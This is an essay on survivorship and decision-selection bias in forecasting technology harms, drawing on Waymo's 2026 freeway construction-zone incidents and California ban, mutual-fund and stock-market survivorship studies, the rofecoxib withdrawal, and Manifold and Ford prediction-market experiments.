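On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The Washington Times (2026) reported that one passenger, Elliot Slade, recalled his car reaching 70 miles an hour in the closed lane while nobody answered his calls for help.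 The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars by updating their software. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably and slow the car down if it might be in one. According to the filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. The return was evidently gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described it as just beginning on 29 July.

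The repair did not last. Waymo cars had at least eight more incidents of this kind between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Wilkins also says that Waymo updated the software on 6 November and that three cars drove into a coned-off lane a few days later. The DMV says three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Either these were separate events or one of the dates is wrong. If Wilkins has the order right, the latest repair failed within days.

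On 6 November another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were working. Waymo's spokesperson said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The company nevertheless suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. It continued its street service and its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

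The freeway ban was still in place at the end of November. Waymo had filed two more recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The freeway recall still had no final fix on 28 November, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards, and has set no timetable for a decision.

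### What regulators respond to

| | Miles driven beforehand | Harm in the incident | Official response | Days until response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Over 2 million, with a human backup | One death | Arizona suspends testing | 8 |
| Cruise, 2023 | Over 5 million driverless | One serious injury | California suspends driverless permits | 22 |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Over 300 million driverless, on all roads | None | California bars driverless cars from freeways | 6 |

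The incidents that hurt nobody brought the fastest official response, but also the mildest, since Waymo could keep operating on the same streets. The response was fast partly because the DMV had already seen Waymo restrict the service and repair the software after the incidents in May, and the cars had still kept entering construction zones. In this case, early incidents did predict later ones, even though the repair was meant to prevent them.

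California's rules also let officials close an area to driverless cars in an emergency. A company whose cars enter the area may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The penalty can apply even if no one is hurt.

A stopping rule based on near misses can remove dangerous fleets before they kill anyone, because near misses are far more common than deaths. In the simple model of Waymo's first two billion miles, only deaths end a programme, so the model could understate the selection effect. The size of any understatement depends on whether near misses predict deaths. A fleet that wrongly enters construction zones may be excellent everywhere else, and a regulator who closed it entirely would then remove a fairly safe fleet from the group.

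Three companies are too small a sample to estimate the chance that a given incident ends a programme, and they operated at different times and under different officials. Arizona had welcomed Uber with very light rules, but its governor still acted within eight days of a death. Forecasters should allow for a wide range of responses, including a strong one from a government that has so far been lenient.

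### The same milestone on different roads

A restriction lets a company keep operating but changes which miles it drives. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) notes that after the November suspension, Waymo's whole fleet was back to driving mainly on local roads and minor state highways. Miles on those roads still count towards a mileage milestone.

The effect on the forecast depends on how the fleet's death rate differs between freeways and streets. Suppose a company planned to drive a quarter of its two billion miles on freeways, but a ban makes it drive those miles on streets instead. The rates below are invented.

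| | Deaths per billion street miles | Deaths per billion freeway miles | Total deaths with freeways | Total deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways are harder for the fleet | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Freeways are easier for the fleet | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

In the first row, someone who expects a ban should forecast 2 deaths, while the planned service would have caused 3.5. This gap would exist even if there were only one fleet and everyone knew its death rates exactly, so it isn't caused by the removal of bad fleets.

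The second row is plausible because human drivers generally crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so a ban could remove some of the easiest miles and push up the death total. Waymo's cars have a known fault on freeways, where high speeds make mistakes deadlier, but their overall death rate is not necessarily higher there. Either way, a low total from a fleet confined to city streets would do little to help a regulator decide whether to reopen the freeways. A question with a separate milestone for freeway miles would be more useful.

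### Waymo's record and the IIHS study

Waymo's published record through June 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
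| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file under federal rules, regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles. Waymo weights these rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because driving downtown is riskier per mile than driving in a quiet suburb. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because a federal estimate puts the share never reported to police at 32%. It doesn't make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which if anything makes human drivers look safer in the comparison.

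Waymo had about three serious crashes, compared with an estimated 58 or so for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. The category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't give the death rate needed to forecast fatalities. Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than estimated for human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

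The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. It analysed federal crash data for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles, and left out minor bumps that human drivers seldom report. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's rate was lower in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, but slightly higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles and was still testing. A larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, which is unexpected because some of its cars' sensors do not depend on visible light.

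The IIHS compared Waymo with the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. A sober and attentive driver would be a higher standard. But the average is the right comparison for estimating how road deaths would change when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic.

Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's recent fleet crashes much less often than human drivers on streets in the cities where Waymo has the most experience. They offer little evidence about freeways, because Waymo excludes freeways from its estimates for human drivers and its cars carried no passengers on them during the years the IIHS studied. They also do not show how the cars will perform in cities Waymo has just entered.

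They also come from software that Waymo has since replaced. Bryan Reimer's warning about changing software applies here, because the company rewrote part of its freeway software in June and was doing so again by November. Waymo's earlier results partly answer this concern. Waymo (2026) had reported 94% fewer serious crashes through March, after expanding to airports and a larger area around San Francisco, and the figure through June was 95%. Carol Flannagan, who studies road safety at the University of Michigan, thinks the consistency across cities supports the company's conclusions. The agreement between the March and June figures is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because four-fifths of the miles are counted in both. Separate results for each software version would be a better test.

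None of this is representative of robotaxi programmes in general. Waymo is in the data because it kept operating and because it chooses to publish its mileage. American companies must report their crashes but not how far their cars drive, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for a company that withholds its mileage, as a company with a poor safety record has reason to do.

Pooling the companies' records would not solve the problem. Adding Uber's two million miles and Cruise's five million to Waymo's 271.3 million would leave Waymo with about 97% of the total, so the combined crash rate would be almost entirely Waymo's. Yet two of the three programmes failed. A city considering an application from a new operator does not know which of the three that operator will resemble, so the short records of Uber and Cruise matter far more to its decision than their share of the miles suggests.

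## Survivorship in investment funds and prescription drugs

Three robotaxi companies are too few to measure survivorship bias. It is easier to measure in mutual funds, because thousands have opened, hundreds have closed, and researchers have recovered the returns of most of the closed ones. Fewer prescription drugs have been withdrawn, but drugs resemble robotaxis more closely because they can physically harm people and be taken off the market for it.

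### Funds missing from the database

Companies that sell data on funds have little reason to keep records of closed funds, since customers can no longer invest in them. Many databases have therefore listed only current funds and their past returns. Funds tend to close or merge after doing badly, so the average return in such a database is too high.

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) measured the error using monthly returns from 2,071 American share funds between 1962 and 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared, and these had trailed the other 1,346 by about 4% a year. For every possible period within those 34 years, the researchers compared the average return of all funds with the average return of those still open at the end of the period.

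| Length of the period | Overstatement of the average annual return |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07 percentage points |
| 5 years | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.66 |
| 15 years | 0.85 |
| 34 years | 1.06 |

An error of one percentage point a year would lead someone saving for 30 years to overestimate their final wealth by about a third.

The bias grows with time because funds usually close after several bad years, not one. A one-year database still includes most funds that did badly that year, but a 15-year database is missing many of the funds that had a long run of poor returns, because they have closed. Carhart and colleagues prove that if a single bad year decided whether a fund closed, the bias would not depend on the length of the period. When funds are slow to close, a short record can therefore suggest almost no selection.

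Even the full sample has no return data for 53 of the closed funds, so the true bias is probably a little larger.

The bias can also reverse a conclusion. According to Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, 4.5% of surviving American stock funds beat their benchmarks by a statistically reliable margin between 1991 and 2020. Among all funds, including closed ones, 2.4% did, which is less than the 3.2% that luck alone would have produced. The full group therefore gives no sign of skill, though someone who saw only the survivors might conclude that a few managers had it. Dimensional is a fund company that competes with stock-picking managers, so it has an interest in this result.

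### Winners that seem to keep winning

Survivorship can make luck look like skill. Imagine 100 cautious funds that earn 10% every year and 100 risky funds that each year either gain 30% or lose 10%, with equal probability. Both kinds earn an average of 10% a year. If every fund that loses money closes, about 25 risky funds remain after two years, and all of them gained 30% both times. Among the funds still open, those with the highest returns in the first year also had the highest returns in the second, though no manager had any skill.

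Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that this effect could be strong enough to explain published evidence that past returns predict future ones. They simulated 600 equally skilled funds that took different amounts of risk, and removed the worst 10% each year for four years. In *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997) repeated the simulation 5,000 times, with 393 funds left at the end of each run. When they split the survivors into a better and a worse half each year, the better half tended to do better again the next year.

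Among the survivors, split into eight groups by one year's returns, the worst group did better the next year than the groups just above it. Very poor returns suggest a risky fund, and a risky fund that survives must have done well in its other years. Among real funds, however, the worst group usually stayed the worst, so Hendricks and colleagues concluded that differences in performance really persisted for a while.

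Carpenter and Lynch (1999), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, also doubted that survivorship explained the published results. In their simulations, the direction of the bias depended on the rule for closing funds. Closing funds after one bad year never produced enough false persistence to match what earlier studies had found in real funds. Closing them after several bad years produced the opposite error, because funds that lost repeatedly disappeared, while those that lost and then recovered stayed.

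### Stock markets that lasted

Whole stock markets can disappear too. Communist governments ended share trading in Russia after 1917 and in China after 1949, while the longest price records come from markets that stayed open. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) examines how this selection affects estimates of long-run returns. In its model, prices move randomly around a trend, and a market disappears if its prices ever fall to a fixed floor.

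Let μ be the yearly trend in the logarithm of prices, σ its volatility and x the distance between the logarithms of the current price and the floor. Among markets that never reach the floor, expected yearly growth is

μ + 2μ / (e^(2μx/σ²) − 1).

Suppose a market's price has a trend of 2% a year and volatility of 20%, and the market fails if the price drops to half its starting level. Half of all such markets eventually fail, and the other half have expected growth of 6% a year at first. By the time a surviving market's price is eight times the failure level, its expected growth has fallen to about 2.6% a year, because failure has become unlikely. Survivorship therefore inflates the early returns in a long record the most.

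This offered a possible answer to the equity premium puzzle, which is that American shares have outperformed safe government debt by more than standard theories of risk can explain. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, replied that a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance of market failure. For example, if half of all markets fail and wipe out their investors, average final wealth in the surviving markets is twice the average for all markets. Over a century, that doubling adds only 0.7% a year to returns. Adding 3% a year would require about 95% of markets to fail.

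International data support this reply, at least for average returns. In *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (2000), Goetzmann describes a study of 39 markets he did with Philippe Jorion. American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. But many of those markets were small, and when the researchers weighted countries by the size of their economies, growth outside the United States was 3.39%, about one percentage point lower than the American figure. Goetzmann says the difference is too small to explain the puzzle.

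Selection has a larger effect on estimates of disaster. *Stocks for the long run?* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2022) used records from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019 to estimate that a diversified investor has a 12% chance of losing money, after inflation, over 30 years. This is roughly ten times the paper's estimate from American data alone.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. In the VIGOR trial, which Bombardier and colleagues published in 2000, 8,076 patients took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller, for a median of nine months. Rofecoxib halved the rate of ulcers, bleeding and similar complications. But 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.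 Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, but the trial had no placebo group to test this.

A later trial, APPROVe, did compare rofecoxib with a placebo, in 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 people on rofecoxib (1.50 per 100 patient-years) and 26 on the placebo (0.78) had heart attacks, strokes or other blood-clot events. Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

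Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham, who worked at the FDA, had earlier estimated about 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths from 1999 to 2003, counting only those that patients would have avoided by taking celecoxib, a similar drug. The estimates are uncertain, but even the lowest is large.

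Suppose someone had asked in 1999 how much heart disease rofecoxib would cause by its tenth year on the market, with the question void if Merck withdrew the drug first. Merck withdrew it in 2004, so the question would have been void and the heart disease the drug had already caused would not have counted. A list of drugs still sold after ten years would also leave out rofecoxib. The United States had approved three drugs of rofecoxib's class, and by 2009 only celecoxib was still on sale. In a 2016 trial of about 24,000 patients, moderate doses of celecoxib proved no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen. Judging the class by celecoxib alone would therefore badly understate the harm the three drugs had done.

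The withdrawal could have come almost four years earlier. Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the results of trials in the order they became available. In the trials available by the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib were already about 2.3 times as likely to have a heart attack as those in the comparison groups.

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that only three were withdrawn for safety reasons, though about a third acquired a serious new warning. But even rare withdrawals can greatly change the average harm per drug. If 99 of every 100 drugs cause 100 serious injuries each and the other causes 50,000 before it is withdrawn, the average is 100 among the drugs that remain and 599 among all of them. So a forecast conditional on a technology reaching a milestone can leave out most of the expected harm, even when the technology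 is very likely to reach it.

### Falling average risk with no change in anyone's risk

In *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985), Vaupel and Yashin explain how the average risk in a group can fall even though no member's risk changes. Suppose 1,000 people start taking a drug. Half have a 1% chance of a serious reaction each year, and the other half have a 20% chance. Anyone who has a reaction stops taking the drug.

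| Years since starting | Low-risk people still taking it | High-risk people still taking it | Average risk over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 475 | 164 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 452 | 54 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 409 | 6 | 1.3% |

The drug seems to become safer with use only because the mix of users changes. A study of people who had already taken it for ten years would find a risk of 3%, although the average risk for new users is 10.5%. Ray (2003) therefore urged researchers to follow patients from their first prescription. In the gamma model of robotaxi fleets, the average death rate likewise falls because the mix of fleets changes.

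The average could fall in the same way if the drug became safer for everyone. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart if they had a test for high-risk people. If the risk stayed constant both among high-risk people and among everyone else, the fall would come entirely from the changing mix of the two groups. Without such a test, researchers would need to know a lot about how people's risks vary.

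### Counting the dropouts

The most direct remedy is to list every member of the group at the start, record what happens to each, and include those who leave in the average. This requires a complete list and good records of departures, which fund databases often lacked.

In drug trials, correcting for survivorship means following patients after they stop treatment. The first APPROVe report counted only events during treatment or within 14 days after it ended. Baron and colleagues (2008) also counted later events, using a narrower measure: non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes, and deaths from cardiovascular disease, bleeding or unknown causes. On this measure, 59 people assigned to rofecoxib had an event, compared with 34 assigned to placebo, a relative risk of 1.79. The increased risk was therefore still clear when later events were included.

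When a technology can be stopped, this method measures the harm that occurs with the stopping rule in place. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, it gives 4.2 deaths per launch, not the 11 that would occur if every system had to continue. It cannot estimate the harm that the closures prevented.

Averaging the members' individual records can also introduce the opposite bias. In *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, Linnainmaa (2010) points out that some funds close because of bad luck. Their records end before their luck can even out, so they look worse than they were, and no funds close because of good luck to offset this. He estimated that including closed funds in this way understates managers' average skill by 0.76 to 0.85 percentage points a year, almost as much as leaving them out can overstate it. A later version put the error at 0.43 points, according to a summary by the CFA Institute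 (2013), an association of investment professionals.

Linnainmaa compares this with families that keep having children until they have a boy. Across all families there are as many girls as boys, but the average family's share of girls is only 31%, because half the families stop after a single boy. The error comes from averaging separate rates, so calculating one rate from the totals avoids it. The same effect probably exaggerates how dangerous Uber's self-driving cars were. The programme had one death in about two million miles, or 500 per billion, and that death halted the testing.

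### Weighting the survivors

Inverse-probability weighting uses survivors to stand in for similar members of the original group that dropped out. Researchers sort the original group by characteristics measured at the start, estimate each type's chance of surviving, and weight each survivor by one divided by that chance.

In the example of 100 systems, all 50 safe ones reach the milestone, so each has a weight of 1. Only 10 of the 50 unsafe ones do, a chance of 20%, so each has a weight of 5. The safe systems cause 2 deaths each and the unsafe ones 20, so the weighted average is

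(50 × 1 × 2 + 10 × 5 × 20) / (50 × 1 + 10 × 5) = 11.

This matches the interventional forecast, but only because the researchers can tell the two types apart. If they couldn't, they would give every system a 60% chance of survival and the same weight, and the average would stay at 5. In general, they must measure every important factor that affects both survival and harm.

Weighting also requires some survivors of each type. If regulators stopped all 50 unsafe systems, there would be no unsafe systems left to weight, and the average would be 2. If one unsafe system survived, it would have a weight of 50, and half of the weighted total would depend on that system's outcome.

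The economist James Heckman developed a related method to account for unmeasured factors by assuming a mathematical relationship between survival and outcomes. Carhart and colleagues tried it on mutual funds and found that a wrong assumption could be a serious problem.

### Comparing those who would survive either way

Sometimes the two options being compared affect who survives. Suppose a hospital tests a treatment for a dangerous illness and measures patients' quality of life a year later on a scale from 0 to 100. Of every 100 patients, 60 would survive with or without the treatment, 20 would survive only with it, and 20 would die either way.

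| | Number per 100 | Score if treated | Score if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive either way | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Would survive only if treated | 20 | 40 | Dead |
| Would die either way | 20 | Dead | Dead |

The treatment adds 5 points to the score of everyone who would have survived without it, and it saves 20 others. Those 20 are in poor health and pull the average for treated survivors down to 66, compared with 70 for untreated survivors, so the treatment seems to make life worse.

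Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed principal stratification, which groups patients by what would happen to them under each option and compares outcomes only within a group. Here the useful comparison is among the 60 patients who would survive either way. But nobody can identify those patients, because each patient receives only one option.

Researchers can still put limits on the treatment's effect if they assume that it never kills anyone who would otherwise live. Survival rates of 80% with treatment and 60% without it then imply that three quarters of the treated survivors would have lived anyway. Their average score would be 75 if they were the healthiest three quarters and 63 if they were the least healthy, compared with 70 for untreated survivors. The treatment's effect on them therefore lies between a loss of 7 points and a gain of 5, so the data alone cannot show whether it helps.

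Even a perfect comparison of this kind would leave out much of what a safety regulator needs to know. It would compare strict and lenient supervision only among fleets that would reach the milestone under both. This excludes the fleets that only strict supervision would stop, which are probably the most dangerous.

### Forecasting one new technology

Someone forecasting the harm from a single new technology can write a question that counts harm until the technology is discontinued, but has no discontinued examples of it to estimate the answer from. They could use the histories of older technologies, but the result would depend heavily on which ones they chose. Principal stratification requires information about what happens under each option, and a technology that is deployed once provides this information for only one of them.

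Weighting is the easiest of these methods to adapt, because forecasters can replace the missing survival rates with their own estimates. They would have to estimate how likely the technology is to be unsafe, how likely a safe or an unsafe version is to reach the milestone, and how much harm each would do if it got that far. Records of surviving technologies can help with the estimates for a safe version. For an unsafe version, the harm at the milestone is the hardest estimate to check, because the more reliably regulators stop unsafe technologies, the fewer examples there are of what happens when one stays in use.

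## A coin-flip market and Ford's product-feature markets

A decision market is a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each option, whose prices inform or determine a decision. A regulator could use one to compare the options for a new technology that has no track record. For example, traders in one market could forecast a city's road deaths if a robotaxi company gets its permit, and traders in another could forecast them if it does not.

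The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Futarchy is his name for a form of government in which voters would choose the goals and traders in these markets would bet on which policies would achieve them.

Hanson's usual example is a company whose board may dismiss its chief executive. One market prices the shares on the condition that the board dismisses the chief executive, and its trades are void if it does not. A second market works the same way for keeping the chief executive. If the shares trade higher in the first market, that counts in favour of dismissal.

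This advice can be wrong if the board knows more than the traders. Suppose the shares would be worth $100 under a new chief executive. Under the present one they would be worth either $140 or $50, and traders consider these equally likely. Given what the traders know, dismissal is slightly better, because the shares would be worth $100 rather than an average of $95. But the board knows which figure is right and will keep the chief executive only if the shares would be worth $140. Traders who realise this will pay $140 in the "keep" market and $100 in the "dismiss" market, so the prices favour keeping the chief executive by $40.

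The board loses nothing if it acts on its own knowledge, because it then picks the better option every time. The danger is that shareholders who lack that knowledge will treat the prices as advice.

Hanson calls the error decision selection bias. It arises when traders set a conditional price, after which new information may come out and influence the decision. In the board's case, the information is new only to the traders. The stopping rule for a robotaxi fleet follows the same order. Traders forecast the harm the fleet will have done by two billion miles, early crashes then reveal something about the fleet, and a regulator or the company decides whether to keep it running.

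Hanson has discussed the problem since at least 2002, when he used the chief executive example in his slides *Conditional Markets*. He considers it rare. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that he designed the example as a worst case and that the prices seldom point to the wrong decision under other assumptions about how the two share values are related.

That may be true of the ranking, but a forecast of harm also has to get the amount right. If the shares would be worth $140 or $80 under the present chief executive, keeping that person is the better choice on average, and the prices rank it correctly. But the "keep" price is $140, while the average is $110. An error of that size could lead a regulator comparing a death toll with a legal limit to make a serious mistake, even if the market ranked every option correctly.

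### Two coins

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, dynomight reduced the problem to a choice between two coins. In 2025 a Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, turned this thought experiment into a real market.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads and a 41% chance that it is always tails. Each coin has its own market. Twenty-four hours before the markets close, traders learn which way coin B lands. The coin with the higher price at the close is then flipped, and its contracts pay $1 for heads and nothing for tails. The other market is void.

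Before the reveal, coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, so it ought to have the higher price. But consider someone who pays *p* dollars for a contract on coin B. If the coin turns out to be always heads, traders will bid its price up, it will beat coin A and the contract will pay $1. If it is always tails, its price will collapse, coin A will win and the buyer will get *p* back. The buyer's expected profit is

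0.59 × (1 − *p*) + 0.41 × 0.

This is positive at any price below $1, so traders should keep buying until coin B costs nearly $1. Coin A should stay at 60 cents, because the reveal gives no information about how that coin will land.

Traders behaved much as dynomight had predicted. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, the market for coin B soon rose to 90%. Another user created derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the large gap remained.

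A price of 90 cents instead of 100 is reasonable if traders were not certain that the right coin would win. Hanson's analysis of the experiment includes a chance, α, that the wrong coin is chosen after the reveal. The correct price for coin B is then

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

| Chance that the wrong coin wins | Correct price of coin B before the reveal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 cents |
| 5% | 96 cents |
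| 14% | 90 cents |
| 50% | 59 cents |

In the last row, the choice does not depend on what the reveal showed, and the bias disappears. This is why some people propose making a few decisions at random.

Bailey's rules were a good way to get heads. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads, in which case it wins. Otherwise, coin A wins and has a 60% chance of landing heads. The overall chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%, far better than either coin alone. Coin B's price is misleading only to someone who wants to know what would happen if they flipped coin B today.

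### A release that depends on a test

An AI company that tests a model before deciding whether to release it is in much the same position. Suppose the model has a 59% chance of being safe, and the company releases it only if it passes the test. The test passes every safe model but also one in ten dangerous models. Traders bet on whether the model will avoid causing serious harm after release, and their bets are void if the company doesn't release it.

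The chance of release is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.1, or about 63%. Of the models released, 0.59 / 0.631 are safe, so the correct price is about 94 cents. An executive who skipped the test because of this price would release a model with a 41% chance of causing serious harm.

As with the Waymo market, the same price can reflect very different risks. If the model had an 80% chance of being safe and a weaker test missed 28% of dangerous models, the market would also trade at about 94 cents.

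The newsletter article objects that the coin experiment is contrived and compares it to a gerrymandered election. It lists three artificial features: traders know the exact odds, one coin's nature is revealed before the market closes, and the prices determine which market counts.

Only the second of these matters much. Traders with a vague idea of the odds would still overprice coin B, as long as they expected to learn more about it before the choice was made. A committee that waited for the reveal and then picked the better coin would produce the same prices as Bailey's automatic rule. Scheduled reveals may be unusual in politics, but AI models routinely go through them when companies test them shortly before release.

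The same article describes a second experiment, which futarchy "won". A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the rest of Manifold, best of seven. In each round he fixed his move in advance and opened three markets on whether Manifold would win the match, one for each move it could make. Manifold played the move whose market had the highest price, and the other two markets were void. Manifold won 4–3. Random moves would win such a match half the time, and the rules didn't schedule a reveal before each choice, so the result is little help in judging decision selection bias.

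### Deciding before the news arrives

Hanson agrees that coin B's price was badly biased and that basing decisions on it would be a mistake. He advises avoiding the sequence of events that causes the bias. If Bailey had picked a coin just before the reveal, no new information could have affected the choice. Coin B would have traded at 59 cents and coin A at 60, which is the right order.

He recommends announcing a decision shortly before making it, so that traders need not worry about what the decision-maker might learn later. He would also let people with inside knowledge trade, so that prices include what they know. Letting insiders trade would have helped in the chief executive example, because board members could have bid the "keep" price up or down until it matched the truth. It would not help with a safety test that nobody has run yet, because no insider knows the result.

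Insider trading also creates problems for publicly traded companies. Google ran markets on its quarterly goals from 2005 to 2007 but left out the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Otherwise it might have had to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors about problems early.

#### When nobody knows the date of the decision

In reply to the point about timing, dynomight devised a second version of the coin game in which the bias can last until a coin is chosen. The coins are the same, but each day someone draws a random whole number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the game at once, and the coin with the higher price is flipped. A 2 reveals coin B's nature. Any other number changes nothing.

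The game is equally likely to end before the reveal or after it. Imagine 200 games in which coin B has the higher price until the reveal:

- In 100 games, the end comes first. Coin B is flipped every time and lands heads 59 times.
- In the other 100, the reveal comes first. Coin B is always heads in 59 of them, so it wins and lands heads. In the other 41 it loses, and bets on it are void.

Coin B is therefore flipped 159 times and lands heads 118 times, so the correct price is 74 cents. This is above coin A's 60 cents, which confirms the assumption that coin B would be priced higher. Half of all games needlessly end with a flip of the worse coin.

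With these numbers, the loss from this mistake is only one percentage point, but it can be much larger. If coin B had a 45% chance of being always heads, it would still trade at 62 cents before the reveal. A game that ended early would then use a coin 15 percentage points worse than the alternative.

Hanson's solution is to treat waiting as an option. Just before each possible decision, traders would price three choices: flip coin A, flip coin B, or wait. In Bailey's original game, a market held just before the reveal would price coin A at 60 cents, coin B at 59 and waiting at 84. All three prices are correct, and they show that waiting is the best choice. If an early end is as likely as the reveal, as in dynomight's second version, waiting is worth about 72 cents, the average of 60 and 84.

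#### Using the remedy for a deployment

This remedy would change the usual question about AI harm. A market on "launch now" would be void only if the launch did not happen. If a regulator stopped the system a year later, the bets would stand, and the harm done up to then would count. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, the correct forecast would be 4.2 deaths per launch.

It would not produce the interventional forecast of 11 deaths. Nobody is offering to continue deployment whatever happens, so a market on that option would almost always be void.

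After the launch, a regulator could run new markets every few months on whether to continue, restrict or stop the service. These would share the weaknesses of the 50-million-mile forecasts for Waymo. Some decisions must also be made too quickly to use a market. For example, Uber took its test cars off the road the day after the crash in Tempe.

Repeated markets would also need a steady supply of traders, and even Manifold's single Waymo question attracted very few. In his 2002 slides, Hanson identifies thin trading as a separate problem and proposes an automated market maker, software that always offers to buy or sell. Traders then don't need to find a partner, but the price still becomes more accurate only if someone with relevant information trades.

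### Ford's bets on car features

Ford used this kind of software in 2010 to forecast which new features car buyers would like. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed 5,996 trades in 48 of these markets. Employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design bet on whether a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in a focus group at a given price. Each contract started at 50 cents on the dollar. Ford rewarded successful traders with better odds in a lottery for several $100 gift certificates.

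Ford eventually showed every feature in these markets to focus groups and never cancelled a trade. If it had tested only the features its staff liked and cancelled bets on the rest, as a company might be expected to do, the forecasts could have had decision selection bias. Ford did not use the markets to choose what to test. Focus groups are small and expensive, so it combined their answers with the employees' forecasts to get a more reliable estimate of demand.

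The employees' forecasts were too high. On average, contracts traded 10.6 cents above their eventual payout, compared with 1.7 cents at Google and 0.3 cents at Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials whose markets the paper also covers. Ford's most popular features were priced about right, but contracts below 70 cents were substantially overpriced. Features with mixed support among employees apparently never reached the required level of interest.

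The paper's estimates imply that a price of 50 cents became a worse forecast as trading went on.

| When the trade took place | Average payout of a contract priced at 50 cents |
|---|---|
| 3rd to 5th trade | 36 cents |
| 11th to 25th trade | 28 cents |
| 51st to 100th trade | 22 cents |
| After the 100th trade | 19 cents |

The last figure could be off by about 17 cents either way, but 50 cents was too much even at the top of that range. The decline probably reflects a change in which features were trading at 50 cents. Every feature started near that price, including those that would prove popular. As employees bought the popular ones and their prices rose, doubtful features made up a larger share of those still at 50 cents.

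### Why the prices were too high

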